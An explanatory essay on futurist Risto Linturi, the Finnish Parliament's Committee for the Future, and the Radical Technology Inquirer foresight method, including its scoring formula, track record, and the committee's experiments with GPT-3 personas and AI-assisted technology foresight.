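# Risto Linturi on how parliaments should anticipate radical technologies such as AI

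## Why does Linturi want technology foresight inside a parliament?

Risto Linturi is a Finnish futurist and the chief developer of the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), a method that scores a hundred emerging technologies by what each could change in society over about twenty years. The Committee for the Future, a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament, commissioned the method in 2012 and has ordered new rounds since. The latest round ended in May 2026, according to *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a web page by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. Linturi still works on the method and co-wrote *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), which reports the first round that used AI assistance.

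The method belongs to technology foresight, the systematic study of which technologies may emerge and what they could change, done to inform today's decisions. Researchers call it anticipatory governance when a state uses such study to prepare laws, institutions and investments before a change has taken hold. Most countries leave this work to the government and its agencies, but Finland also gives some of it to elected legislators.

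### The Committee for the Future

*Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future* (Tiihonen, 2011) traces the idea to the 1980s. Paula Tiihonen writes as an insider, having been the committee's secretary from its start. In 1986, 133 members of Parliament, researchers and journalists complained to the country's leaders about the lack of long-term planning. A year later, 136 members put a written question to the government and proposed a futures unit inside Parliament. Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa replied that he knew of no parliament that had one.

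The recession of the early 1990s, which followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, changed attitudes. In 1992, 167 of the 200 members signed a motion to require every new government to report to Parliament on its long-term plans. The Constitutional Law Committee would not amend the constitution for this, but Parliament asked for a report anyway. In October 1993 it appointed a temporary committee to respond to the report when it arrived.

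Parliament did not reappoint the committee after the 1995 election, but revived it in February 1996 and gave it the added task of assessing technology. In December 1999, Parliament voted 96 to 73 to make the committee permanent, against the advice of the Constitutional Law Committee. Opponents agreed that the long term matters, but objected that a committee with no laws or budgets to work on was the wrong body to consider it. Some thought that every committee should look ahead in its own field.

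Seventeen members of Parliament sit on the committee today, with seats divided in proportion to party strength. Their counterpart in the government is the prime minister. Their main task is to draft Parliament's reply to the report on the future that the government submits at least once in each four-year term. They also advise other committees, assess technology and run studies on subjects they choose.

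The committee does not handle bills. For *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, the political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) interviewed 14 people in and around the committee and counted 82 formal statements that it gave between 2000 and 2018. Only one dealt with legislation; the rest concerned government reports, budgets and similar documents. In the same years the committee produced 76 publications, on subjects from nanotechnology to municipal democracy, with a research budget of around €70,000 a year.

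The committee's strongest tool is the resolution, a set of demands that it writes into its reply to the government. Once the full Parliament has approved these demands, the government must account for its response in its annual reports. A resolution stays in force across elections until the committee drops it, which is unusual continuity for a parliament. But a resolution is not a law, and Koskimaa and Raunio point out that a government may legitimately ignore the advice if it prefers to please its own supporters.

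Tiihonen advised against giving the committee routine legal work, because a committee that processed bills would soon resemble all the others and lose its reason to exist. There were some obvious candidates, though, and Tiihonen listed among them licences for nuclear power stations, which can fix energy policy for fifty years, and rules on genetically modified crops. Such work might attract ambitious members who would otherwise see little influence in a seat on the committee.

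### Linturi's case, premise by premise

Linturi has made his case in pieces, partly in work with three co-authors and partly in statements to the committee. Two of the co-authors helped to draft the committee's own statements, one as its senior adviser and one as a member of Parliament, so these are the views of people with a stake in the committee. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A technology that transforms one sector often grows up in another. The mobile phone industry gave the lithium battery its first big push; carmakers took it seriously later, and power companies that needed to store electricity later still. Developers start where customers will pay a lot or will put up with low quality, and other sectors join once someone else has borne the early costs. Linturi shares this premise with his co-authors.
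2. Specialists in a single sector therefore tend to miss what is coming. People judge a novelty from their own experience, and nobody is at home in the technology of every field. This too is a joint premise. The co-authors aimed it at sector-by-sector foresight in general, and applying it to ministries is a further step, though a short one.
3. New laws and public investments take years to plan and carry out, so foresight has to reach about twenty years ahead. Linturi and his co-authors add that, on one study's evidence, new technological ideas realise much of their potential within twenty years of the first patent. Their example is a city that is laying out its streets now, for cars that may later spend less time parked, and may store electricity for the grid when they are.
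4. A legislature has to notice a change while policy can still influence it. Here the argument restates the committee's mandate. On its web page, the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, Parliament describes the aim as recognising political themes while the alternatives are "still completely open and under development".
5. Small steps from the present may never reach a distant goal. This premise is Linturi's own. Linturi (2022), in *Aihe-ehdotuksia kysymyksinä*, a list of topics proposed to the committee, compared climate policy to a builder who wants to get to the opposite shore and makes his pier a little longer every year. The work is easy in the shallows and gets harder as the water deepens, and what the builder needed was a boat. Linturi's advice is to begin from the goal and work backwards, a technique that futurists call backcasting.

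The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is supported by well-chosen examples such as batteries and the automation of cars, which came out of the IT industry. These examples don't show how often the pattern holds, and the case for scanning all technologies, rather than the ten that a transport ministry already watches, depends on its being common. The second premise has some support from inside the political system. *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), the Parliament of Finland's minutes of a debate in May 2026, records the committee's chair, Anna Kontula, complaining that government and politics are built to work on one theme and one sector at a time. Kontula was talking about the ecological crisis, but her complaint matches the premise.

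The premises support broad, early foresight somewhere in the state, but they don't show why it should be in a parliament. A prime minister's office could also do it, and would be closer to the officials who draft the laws.

Others give reasons for placing foresight in a parliament. Tiihonen argues that because the government proposes and Parliament approves, members under a majority government can change little in a bill that the coalition parties have already agreed on. Long-term policy is one of the few areas where they can take the initiative, provided they have a body equipped for it. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, add that a parliamentary committee brings the opposition into the work, makes the government answer for its own foresight, and lets researchers and companies work with it without picking a side. Such a committee may also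 last longer. One of their interviewees contrasted Finland with Sweden, where government-run foresight has been short-lived.

These arguments concern democracy and durability, while Linturi's concern information. The case for doing foresight inside a parliament needs both kinds, and the durability claim is so far based on a comparison of two countries.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A harder objection, which applies wherever the foresight is done, is that legislators who follow Linturi's fourth premise will act when they know least about a technology's effects. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it cheaply, but nobody can yet tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms, habits and infrastructure have grown up around it, and change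 is slow and expensive.

The RTI offers a partial answer. The first part is to make the forecast less ambitious. Linturi and his co-authors look for a function that many people would pay for and the bottleneck that stands in its way, then group all the developing solutions that might remove it, without predicting which product will win. They call such a group, driverless vehicles for example, an anticipated radical technology. A legislature can start to think about liability, road rules and professional drivers without knowing whose car will work best. The second part is to review the technologies every few years. In 2013 the method treated big data as one technology, but by 2018 its developers had split it into several narrower ones, because the unrealised potential had moved from collecting data to processing it.

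This removes only part of the dilemma. It helps a parliament decide where to look, but is much less help in deciding what to enact, because the harm a technology does often depends on details that the method deliberately leaves out, such as who owns it, how they charge for it, and which version spreads first. Linturi and his co-authors concede part of this. They accept that they cannot pick winners, and they think this matters little for regulation but may matter for judging how urgent an investment is.

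Reassessment is also limited because it corrects the forecast but not the law, which somebody still has to change. Collingridge trusted easily reversible decisions more than better prediction, which is in tension with the third premise. Roads, power grids and school systems are the reason for wanting a twenty-year horizon, but they are also where a wrong guess would do the most harm. A cautious reading of Linturi's argument is that early foresight justifies early study, and perhaps the removal of obstacles, well before it justifies large commitments. The co-authors come close to this when they write that no complex scenario is reliable enough on its own to be the basis of policy.

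### Has the committee made a difference?

Most of the evidence suggests that it has a small, indirect influence. Koskimaa and Raunio found that its long reports get little attention in Parliament, where few members have time for them, and probably have more readers in the ministries. Interviewees could name some reports, such as those on social welfare reform and digital education, whose ideas later appeared in government programmes, and others that they considered very good but that had no effect.

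The committee's defenders point to its former members. Four of the six prime ministers who took office between 2000 and the time of that study had sat on it. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it from 2003 to 2007 and led the government from 2011 to 2014, said that the experience had significantly affected his political priorities. Juha Sipilä, prime minister from 2015, started policies on themes he had worked on there. This record is hard to interpret, because ambitious newcomers who would have risen anyway may join the committee. Katainen's remark is also weak evidence, because he made it at an anniversary party.

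Hanretty and Koskimaa's later study, *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (2025), deals with that problem better. It measured how much members of Parliament talk about the future in plenary speeches, and compared the same people before, during and after their time on the committee. This makes it much less likely that the result merely reflects which members choose to join. Members of the committee say roughly one more sentence about the future in every three hundred. The effect is statistically significant but, as both researchers say, modest. Nobody has yet shown a comparable effect on laws or budgets. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) state outright that they describe how such a committee *could* affect policy and do not measure whether it does.

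People close to the committee have been frank about this. Tynkkynen, in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, asks whether the committee adds value or duplicates the work of others, and reports that some members of Parliament regard it as second tier. Koskimaa and Raunio suggest a structural reason for its low standing. Its members will split into government and opposition, like the rest of Parliament, if they take up the most divisive questions. Avoiding those questions lets the committee keep its calm, seminar-like way of working, but its work may then go unnoticed. They observe that one could see the committee as a "harmless sideshow", and that its harmlessness helps explain why it has survived.

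Its reputation is higher abroad. United Nations University describes it as a global model for foresight in parliaments. Koskimaa and Raunio count eight parliaments that now have such a committee, in Austria, Brazil, Chile, Finland, Iceland, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay. Estonia and South Korea have research institutes that involve legislators in similar work. That is a small number of committees thirty years after the first was set up, and most of the others are recent.

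In October 2022 the Finnish committee hosted the first World Summit of the Committees of the Future in Helsinki, where Linturi gave a short demonstration of AI. The Committee for the Future's *The World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2022* (2022) lists participants from twelve other parliaments, including those of Canada, Poland, Thailand and Vietnam. That number overstates how widely committees for the future have spread, because some participants came from ordinary subject committees. Vietnam, for example, sent the chairman of its committee on science, technology and the environment. The delegates declared, as one would expect of such a gathering, that parliaments are "the most appropriate institutions" to support future-oriented decisions (World Summit of the Committees of the Future, 2022). Di Berardo's *Finland Mini Trip Report* (2022) noted that they planned to meet again in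 Uruguay a year later.

### The resolution of May 2026

A recent case better shows what the committee can obtain at home. In 2025 the government sent Parliament the first part of its report on the future, an analysis of Finland's surroundings with four scenarios for 2045. The committee heard dozens of experts and drafted a reply. On 27 May 2026 Parliament adopted the reply's eight demands, listed in the Parliament of Finland's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026).

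Parliament's most concrete demand is to reverse the order in which each government produces its two reports, which is now a broad analysis first and a report on a chosen theme afterwards. It wants the thematic report at the start of the term, while there is still time to act on it, and the broad analysis about a year before an election, so that every party can use it. Tiihonen had already asked for an earlier report in 2011, and Koskimaa and Raunio noted in 2020 that the committee's reply tends to reach the full Parliament at the very end of the term, when members are busy with other things. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo agreed with the demand. According to the Parliament of Finland's minutes, he said that he would have found such a paper very valuable when he led the last coalition talks.

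A demand like this may well have some effect. The Committee for the Future's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), its reply to the government, records that all the ministries prepared the 2025 report together because Parliament had asked for that in an earlier resolution. The committee does get results on procedure, even if they take a full electoral term.

The committee has achieved less on substance. Parliament also asked the government to promote a law on responsibility towards future generations. The committee itself doesn't process bills, but all its party groups are drafting one together, which they can do as members of Parliament. Orpo was less enthusiastic about this request, saying that the idea was at least worth looking into and that a study could be the first step.

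Kontula told the chamber that preparing for AI was necessary and urgent. Parliament adopted a one-sentence demand that the government raise its preparedness for the changes AI brings and, more generally, for uncertainty and continuous crises. The demand specifies no ministry, deadline or sum of money. Experts had told the committee that the government's report should have integrated radical technological developments more firmly into its overall picture, which is the purpose of Linturi's method. Several ministries had also admitted that they do not systematically connect foresight to their budgets. Parliament did not make a separate demand on either point.

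## How does the Radical Technology Inquirer work, and how well has it done?

Linturi, Osmo Kuusi and Toni Ahlqvist published the first version of the RTI in 2013. Linturi checked its forecasts in 2016, and in 2018 he and Kuusi redesigned much of the method for a second full round. The 2018 version is the easiest to examine because Linturi and three co-authors described it step by step in the *European Journal of Futures Research* (2022). The AI-assisted reports of 2025 and 2026 build on it. The 2018 method starts from news about technology and ends with a ranked list of a hundred technologies and proposals for legislators.

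### From news links to a hundred technologies

The raw material comes from a Finnish-language Facebook group that the project set up in March 2013. Anyone who starts a discussion there must link to a breakthrough, or to a major advance in an older technology, that could radically change at least one function of society. Other members then discuss its potential and add more links. Up to 2,600 people took part before the 2018 report. Linturi and Kuusi chose 1,600 of the links, which 213 people had suggested.

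They often preferred popular science to the original papers because it is easier to read and get hold of, and they used business news to see who was paying for what. Nearly all the contributors were Finnish and only 26 of the 213 were women, although the links led to about 400 sources around the world. A large group finds things that a small one misses, but it mostly finds what is in the news. Linturi (2016) pointed out in *Technological change 2013–2016* that this is a weakness, because some services, such as crowdsourcing platforms, become important gradually as they gain users, and journalists notice them only once they already matter.

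Linturi and Kuusi sorted the articles into ten groups and divided these into a hundred anticipated radical technologies (ARTs), one for each bottleneck. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, but they are separate ARTs because different problems hold them back. The driverless car is an ART, and so are several of its components, because these have other uses. One development can therefore appear in the ranking several times. The top ten in 2018 included driverless vehicles, the scanning of their surroundings and the real-time 3D modelling of those surroundings.

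### Twenty functions of society

The other half of the method describes what people want from technology. Linturi began with an intuitive list of purposes and compared it with industrial classifications and business directories, asking which purpose each kind of organisation mainly serves. A church, for example, provides meaning in life. He stopped when he had matched every kind of organisation to a purpose. This produced twenty global value-producing networks (GVNs), ranging from passenger transport and energy to existential meaning and power structures.

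Each network has a dominant regime and a challenger regime, an idea from Frank Geels's research on how technological systems replace one another. In passenger transport, the dominant regime is public transport and private cars with drivers, and the challenger is driverless transport as a service. In health care, self-diagnosis, game-like incentives and individual nutrition challenge the existing system and its general recommendations. Linturi and his co-authors expect the two regimes to coexist by 2037.

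Allowing only one challenger per network loses some information. For food, the workshops produced several credible futures, including city farming with robot kitchens and fully robotised farming in the countryside. Linturi and his co-authors chose the city version because it differs more clearly from the present. This choice makes sense in a method for finding radical change, but it favours the most dramatic future over the most likely one.

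### How the scoring works

Linturi and Kuusi rated the maturity of each technology on a seven-level scale:

1. A reliable research team has published a theoretical model in which the breakthrough is possible.
2. Laboratory tests have confirmed the principle.
3. A laboratory prototype works, but its cost or durability is still a problem.
4. A prototype meets the requirements for commercial production.
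5. Several well-funded companies are racing to develop a production version, or one is nearly ready.
6. Customers are receiving products in growing numbers, and prices should fall considerably.
7. Competing products are on the market, demand is rising, and the products still have known room for improvement.

They then considered all 2,000 pairs of a technology and a network. Where they saw evidence of a possible effect, they described it in a short statement, which the method calls a weak signal, and gave it a score. These are the criteria, with examples from logistics:

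| Points | What the mature technology would do | Example from logistics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing for which there is tangible evidence | Genetics of cells |
| 1 | Bring enough concrete benefit to be worth using | 3D printing to automate road repairs |
| 3 | Change costs by €2–20 per person a year, or everyday life by 1–10 hours | Light, strong nanomaterials for aircraft |
| 5 | Change costs by €20–200 per person a year, or everyday life by 10–100 hours | Cheap solar power for electric transport |
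| 10 | Offer one way to make the challenger regime possible, with an effect above €200 per person a year or on the weekly life of one person in ten | Small processors that leave drones more room for freight |
| 20 | Form an irreplaceable part of the challenger regime, with an effect of the same size | Real-time 3D modelling of a vehicle's surroundings |

The points measure the size of an effect, whether helpful or harmful. Ray guns, for example, get one point in logistics because they can disrupt traffic. The Facebook group and 88 experts in 12 workshops reviewed the preliminary work, and Linturi and Kuusi then decided the final scores.

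The last step is a formula. If $m$ is a technology's maturity and $s_1$ to $s_{20}$ are its scores for the twenty networks, its anticipated total value is

$$V = m \times (s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{20}).$$

Cloud computing's scores added up to 57 and its maturity was 7, so its value was 57 × 7 = 399. Curing and preventing dementia scored 20 points for health, 10 for existential meaning and a few small scores elsewhere, for a total of 44. With a maturity of 3, its value was 44 × 3 = 132. Neural networks and deep learning came first with 191 × 5 = 955.

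### Why general-purpose technologies come out on top

Maturity explains much of the gap between cloud computing and a treatment for dementia, but not all of it. A dementia treatment as mature as cloud computing would have a value of 308, well short of cloud computing's 399. Yet cloud computing is not essential to any of the twenty challenger regimes. It scores 10 for one, the exchange of goods and services, and between 1 and 5 for thirteen others.

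A specialised technology can't overcome this. If it transformed one network completely and did nothing for the others, its value could never exceed 20 × 7 = 140. In slides from April 2018, Linturi (2018) gave the 25th-ranked technology a value of 360. A fully mature technology with only 3 points for every network would reach 420, even though its combined effect could be as small as €40 per person a year. A single score of 20 can stand for any amount above €200. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to a technology's total benefit.

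Linturi and his co-authors interpret the sum of the scores differently. They think it indicates how likely researchers and investors are to support a technology, since one that is useful in many markets has more potential backers. Their example is the internet in 1993. They argue that nobody could have shown then that it was critical to any one network, but that it would probably have earned between 1 and 5 points for most of them. Many of those scores would have been too low in hindsight, but the total would still have been high.

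This is a good argument for counting breadth, but it doesn't support multiplying by maturity. The co-authors describe the internet's applications in 1993 as immature. At maturity level 3, even 5 points for each of the twenty networks would give the internet a value of only 300, too low for the top 25 of 2018. It would have had different competitors on a 1993 list, so this doesn't settle where it would have ranked. But the multiplication does push early-stage technologies down the list, and legislators most need to hear about those if they want to act while the outcome is still open. A technology with the maximum score for every network and a maturity of 1 would have a value of 400, one point more than cloud computing. For early warning, the sums before multiplying by maturity are probably more useful than the final ranking.

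### What legislators receive

The 2018 round also produced proposals for changing the law. Ville Vähämäki, the member of Parliament who chaired the steering group, writes in the preface to *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2018) that the project aimed to identify 100 legislative objectives that would make it easier to adopt the technologies. It also looked for 100 new professions and found 200. The report groups the objectives and professions by network, so a legislator interested in health or transport can start with that network instead of reading through the technologies.

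Linturi's slides include a draft sheet for energy with five such objectives. The first two were to let people trade electricity directly with each other and to let small local grids operate independently of the main network. The third was to permit wind power from kites, with a note on whether such a kite is legally an aircraft. The others were to treat energy storage as part of the transmission network, with a short depreciation period, and to regulate the storage of liquid fuels and the use of fuel cells.

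These prompts for a legislator are far from draft laws, but the question about the kite shows that the method can identify a specific legal obstacle before any business depends on the answer. The draft is also mostly permissive. Only the last objective clearly calls for a restriction, which isn't surprising, since the exercise was meant to ease adoption.

The slides do record possible harms, in a grid that gives each network's transformation up to three pluses and three minuses for each of ten social goals. Driverless passenger transport has three pluses and no minuses for labour productivity and for equality between regions. For income differences and unemployment it has one plus and two minuses. The transformation of health care has three pluses and three minuses for well-being and health. A committee could use these marks to decide which experts to invite, though it would still have to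 find out what the harm would be and who would suffer it.

Linturi and his co-authors leave the decision to politicians. They write that parliament can speed up a transformation by removing legal and technical barriers, or slow it down by protecting those with an interest in the dominant regime. Their account of why a parliament might want to slow a transformation is narrow, since the new system could also be unsafe or unfair.

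### The 2016 follow-up

The committee asked Linturi to check how the technologies on the 2013 list had progressed. On average, the 25 highest-ranked technologies had matured fastest, followed by the next 25, and the order held for the rest of the list. Vähämäki, who wrote the foreword, considered this the key result and called the model "one of the best, if not the best" in the world.

The journal article concedes that there were "some clear misses" but doesn't name them. Some of the technologies rated highly in the original list may be among them. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015), the English edition, gave four stars to 25 technologies, including self-driving cars, cheap solar energy and fast-charging batteries, but also drugs to prevent dementia, "schools in the cloud" and robotic legs. Dementia had fallen far outside the top 25 by 2018,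 although the change of scoring method may partly explain this. The networks for education and help for disabled people had changed least in those five years. Linturi and his co-authors blame entrenched power structures in education and a lack of investment in technology for disabled people.

Neural networks and deep learning, which ranked first in 2018, had no entry of their own in 2013. The closest entries were pattern recognition, with three stars, and predictive analytics, with two.

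Still, the ranking contained some information about progress. If the two had been unrelated, the four groups would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of finishing in the right order. The follow-up can't show whether Linturi and his colleagues knew anything in 2013 that investors did not.

The difficulty lies in the 2013 scoring. Experts judged each technology's potential for each of the twenty networks, as in 2018. But the ranking also reflected how likely each technology was to reach the market and become common, which the project judged from technical readiness, scientific advances and investment in product development. Well-funded technologies thus had an advantage in the ranking, and their funding would also tend to produce progress by 2016. A list of the best-funded technologies might have done just as well, but the published results don't include that comparison. Linturi and his co-authors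 suggest a related explanation, that technologies with uses in many sectors attract larger and steadier investment, but acknowledge that they haven't tested it.

The people who judged the outcome weren't independent either. Linturi had co-developed the method, wrote the follow-up and moderated the Facebook group with Olli Hietanen, the committee's permanent expert. The steering group included Hietanen, Kuusi and Ahlqvist. Much of the evidence came from about a thousand news links that 132 people had posted in the group, and members who knew the 2013 list may have paid more attention to its top-ranked technologies. Linturi reduced this risk by checking all hundred technologies separately, and found some advances that the group had missed. A stronger test would have used outside judges who didn't know the original ranking.

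The follow-up also covered less than three years of a twenty-year forecast, and it measured whether technologies had matured, not whether society had changed. The larger claims are still unresolved, such as the prediction that several of the technologies will each have a greater impact by 2037 than the internet and smartphones. That prediction comes from Parliament's summary of the 2018 report, in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*.

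### Objections to the method

Linturi and his co-authors list several limitations, starting with the scores all being settled by two people. They considered a panel of experts for each network, but a 5 in health has to mean the same as a 5 in logistics, and the panels would have needed an unrealistic amount of time to learn about each other's fields. This is a fair reason for having the same people balance the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. One of Linturi's slides shows how hard the comparisons are. For the 3D printing of biological material, it gives 5 points under health for printed replacement organs and 3 under experiences for exotic food such as dodo steak. A second pair of scorers could rate a sample of the 2,000 combinations without seeing the first pair's numbers, which would at least show how much the scores depend on personal judgement.

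Another limitation is that each technology has a single maturity value for all its uses. In 2018, augmented reality glasses, which add images to what the wearer sees, were close to maturity for maintenance work, but for entertainment they were still too bulky and expensive and had too few applications. Linturi and his co-authors say they lacked the resources to judge each use separately, and that money spent on a technology in one network generally helps it to mature for the others. The argument about spending may hold for hardware, but it is less convincing where the obstacle is a law or a professional habit in one sector.

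The method also doesn't show the path from the starting point to 2037, including which advance has to come first or how one change could block another. The co-authors reply that the forecast doesn't depend on any one solution succeeding. They suggest that future versions of the RTI could use a model developed by Kuusi and another researcher, Martin Meyer, which separates the advances needed in the first ten years from those that depend on them. This would make the method more useful to a parliament, because the order of events determines which law is urgent.

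The scores also leave out indirect effects, which is odd for a method meant to reveal effects across sectors. If virtual reality leads people to spend more time on digital goods, for example, they may need fewer deliveries, but the logistics score doesn't reflect this.

Finally, the method is likely to find change everywhere, because a technology qualifies as an ART only if there has been a recent breakthrough or it is clearly spreading in the market, and there are a hundred such technologies and only twenty networks. Linturi and his co-authors were surprised and somewhat alarmed that key technologies had matured in all twenty networks by 2016, and that in 2018 they could define a plausible challenger for every network. A network without any progress would have been more surprising.

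### Who has used it?

Most of the evidence of use comes from the people who made or commissioned the method. The 2022 article reports that the City of Helsinki used the 2018 report as a source in its long-term planning, that the Finnish photonics industry cited it in an analysis of its own future, and that many of the committee's statements refer to the results. Two of the article's authors helped draft those statements. One statement on AI, the Committee for the Future's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 5/2018 vp* (2018), mentions the committee's own monitoring of radical technologies. But the committee ordered the study, so its references to it are weak evidence of influence. In 2016 Linturi made a stronger claim, that some little-known topics from the first report had since led to regulatory changes that opened new markets, but he gave no example alongside it.

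The European Commission's interest is better evidence, because it shows that an outside institution found the approach worth paying for. In 2017 the Commission started a project called RIBRI (Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer) to produce a European version of the method, adapting the 2013 model to different aims. The project's final report, *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future*, came out in June 2019. Its acknowledgements list Kuusi among the workshop speakers and thank a "PhD Panel" of 16 people for completing a survey on value networks "under severe time pressure". RIBRI doesn't test the Finnish forecasts. It also doesn't test the newer scoring, because the project gathered most of its data before the 2018 report was available.

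The framework has since been used several times in Finland. While coordinating a national survey on new genomic techniques for the Commission, the Board for Gene Technology asked the committee whether it had considered gene technology since 2018. In response, Linturi updated the relevant parts of the RTI. This is the clearest case of another public body asking the committee for this kind of knowledge. The committee also commissioned a study of technologies for preventing pandemics and limiting their harm.

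In the third application, *Towards a better future* (Linturi, 2021) assessed how technology could help to achieve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Linturi described each challenger regime as if it had become mainstream, well regulated and without major problems, and then asked which goals it would support and what threats and tensions it would bring. This approach is useful for deciding which futures are worth pursuing, but it assumes the good regulation that a parliament would have to provide.

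## How has AI been used in the committee's own foresight work?

The committee first tried AI in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. While considering a European Commission report on strategic foresight, it questioned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 much as it would question an expert witness. Linturi documented the experiment in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä* (2021) and attached the transcripts. At that time he saw AI as a way to find better questions for experts. Five years later, he and four colleagues used it in most steps of a full RTI round.

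### Muskie and Saara

GPT-3 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word. To produce each reply in a conversation, a chat service called Project December sent GPT-3 a description of the scene and the roles, followed by everything said so far, and GPT-3 generated the next line. Linturi compares the description to the opening of a scene in a play. The description mattered a great deal because GPT-3, unlike a human witness who comes to Parliament, could rely only on the text it was sent to interpret the occasion.

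The experiment used two such descriptions. "Muskie", modelled on Elon Musk, was a technology entrepreneur who saw technical advances as the solution to most problems. "Saara", modelled on the climate activist Greta Thunberg, was an expert in environmental policy who wanted to support her arguments with facts. Each description included a sample answer, in which Muskie recommended urban farming under LED lamps and Saara called for binding targets to reduce food waste.

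Linturi and Maria Höyssä, the committee's permanent expert, began with rehearsals to learn how to phrase questions. Committee members then sent in questions, and Linturi and Höyssä reworded five of them and put them to both personas. They wanted answers that would show how GPT-3 handled difficult subjects, rather than the best possible answers. Finally, the committee directed the conversation itself at a meeting, asking mainly about poverty. It ended by asking both personas about their weekend plans, to see whether they would stay in character.

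One member asked how AI could raise Finland's birth rate. As Muskie, GPT-3 brought up immigration, called it problematic, and insisted that the problem had no solution because people have fewer children as they get richer. As Saara, it replied that Finland was better placed than the rest of Europe and had enough people. The questioner had to try four more times before it suggested finding a way for people to have both work and a family.

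The transcripts contain many errors. In rehearsal, Saara claimed that renovating buildings to save energy could create over 500,000 jobs in Finland, "nearly half of the workforce", when the workforce is more than 2.5 million. At the meeting, Muskie claimed to run a start-up in Russia, which was not in the description. Linturi pointed out one passage in which Muskie digressed into illogical praise of Elon Musk, but some of the summaries are tidier than the conversations. For example, Linturi reports that Muskie proposed immigration but leaves out the objection that came with it.

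Linturi concluded that the answers had to be checked before anyone relied on them, and that their usefulness depended heavily on the role description and the human's side of the conversation. But the dialogues produced broad views of how different issues are connected. Experts often overlook what lies outside their speciality, so Linturi recommended holding several dialogues with different personas before the experts arrive. The committee could then ask broader questions and notice more easily where an expert's view was limited.

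That is a sensible use of an unreliable tool, since a bad question harms a committee much less than a bad answer. But the experiment didn't test whether it works, which would have required comparing the questions members ask experts with and without such a dialogue beforehand.

The contrast between the personas also couldn't support a larger claim that Linturi made at first. Linturi's draft of 7 April said it showed that the framing of a question affects GPT-3 considerably more than any bias in its training data. The final statement, four days later, said only that the aim was to show this. The change was justified because both personas used the same model, so the training data never varied. Even the effect of the roles is hard to isolate, because the questioner's follow-ups differed and the same persona could vary from one run to the next. Saara had quoted many more figures in the first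 rehearsals than in the one Linturi documented. A simple control would have been to put identical questions several times to each persona, and to GPT-3 without a persona, and then ask someone to sort the answers without knowing which was which.

### From rejection to a pilot

In 2022, Linturi, Höyssä and two co-authors acknowledged that scoring the RTI by hand was slow, but they rejected AI as a remedy. They thought it would be weak at understanding social needs, and even weaker at imagining how to meet them by means that don't fully exist yet. This was compatible with the 2021 advice, because scoring a technology for legislators requires much more reliability than suggesting questions.

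Three years later, one of those co-authors, Ville Vähämäki, called AI "a valuable partner" in the foreword to *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025), a report that Linturi and Höyssä had helped to write. The report describes a pilot project that the committee commissioned because the RTI needed too much labour and the committee wanted to pass Linturi's expertise on to a research institution. Researchers at the University of Turku took on the project.

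The pilot ran from September 2024 to March 2025 and covered a single technology, humanoid robots. It aimed to anticipate what the robots might change and to test whether AI could reduce the human work without lowering the quality people had achieved in 2018. According to EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, a human analyst first used web searches to describe the current state of the robots and revised the 2018 descriptions of the twenty functions of society. The team then used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. GPT o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for ways the robots might affect each function, over several rounds, and then evaluated those effects. The analyst judged whether the results were credible, and the team kept a record of the prompts and replies.

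For the manufacture of goods, the models listed mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, new social classes based on who owns robots, and products that factories could customise without much retooling. For activities at a distance, they listed robots as physical stand-ins for absent people, insurance markets for robots, and anonymous crime. Björkroth and colleagues concluded that humanoid robots would transform most of the twenty functions over the next 5 to 20 years, and that many of the effects could widen the gap between people with and without access to robots.

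Their main finding about the method was that carefully guided AI had identified effects even more comprehensively than experts using the RTI had before. They thought this was because the RTI makes a model connect a technology with the specific goals of each function, while an open question tends to produce familiar answers. Muskie and Saara had worked in a similar way, by making one model answer from two fixed points of view.

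This also helps explain why the 2022 objection stopped being convincing. Humans had already written down what people need from health care or transport, so the models did not have to work it out. The pilot therefore shows that AI can fill in a framework that humans have built, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could have built a good one.

The comparison with the experts was uneven. The 2018 round had to cover 2,000 pairs of a technology and a function, while the pilot covered only twenty, with about seven pages on each. Any method would look more comprehensive with that much more space. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, especially when a model can produce dozens of possible uses in seconds. Vähämäki writes that AI reduced the time needed to a fraction, but gives no hours for either method.

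Björkroth and colleagues report that early runs concentrated on benefits and direct consequences, and that the team had to write special prompts to bring out harms and risks to whole systems. The format and length of the answers also varied between runs, which the team considered minor but took as a reason to set up clear quality checks. The first problem matters more to a legislature, because if the balance between benefits and harms depends on the prompt, a reader can't treat that balance as a finding about robots.

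The pilot may also have strengthened the RTI's tendency to find change everywhere. The 2018 rules at least allowed a score of zero, but a model instructed to find connections will usually find some, and there is no obvious point at which it should stop and report that a technology will make little difference.

### The full inquiry of 2026

During the pilot, AI companies introduced "deep research" modes, in which a model searches the web at length and writes up what it finds with references. According to EPTA, these modes made it possible to use AI to scan new technologies as well as to assess their effects. The same five authors then did a full round in 2025 and 2026. The Committee for the Future's April minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 18/2026 vp* (2026), record a draft programme for a release event on 27 May 2026. Parliament adopted its one-sentence demand on preparing for AI the same day, so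 the report came too late to inform the debate.

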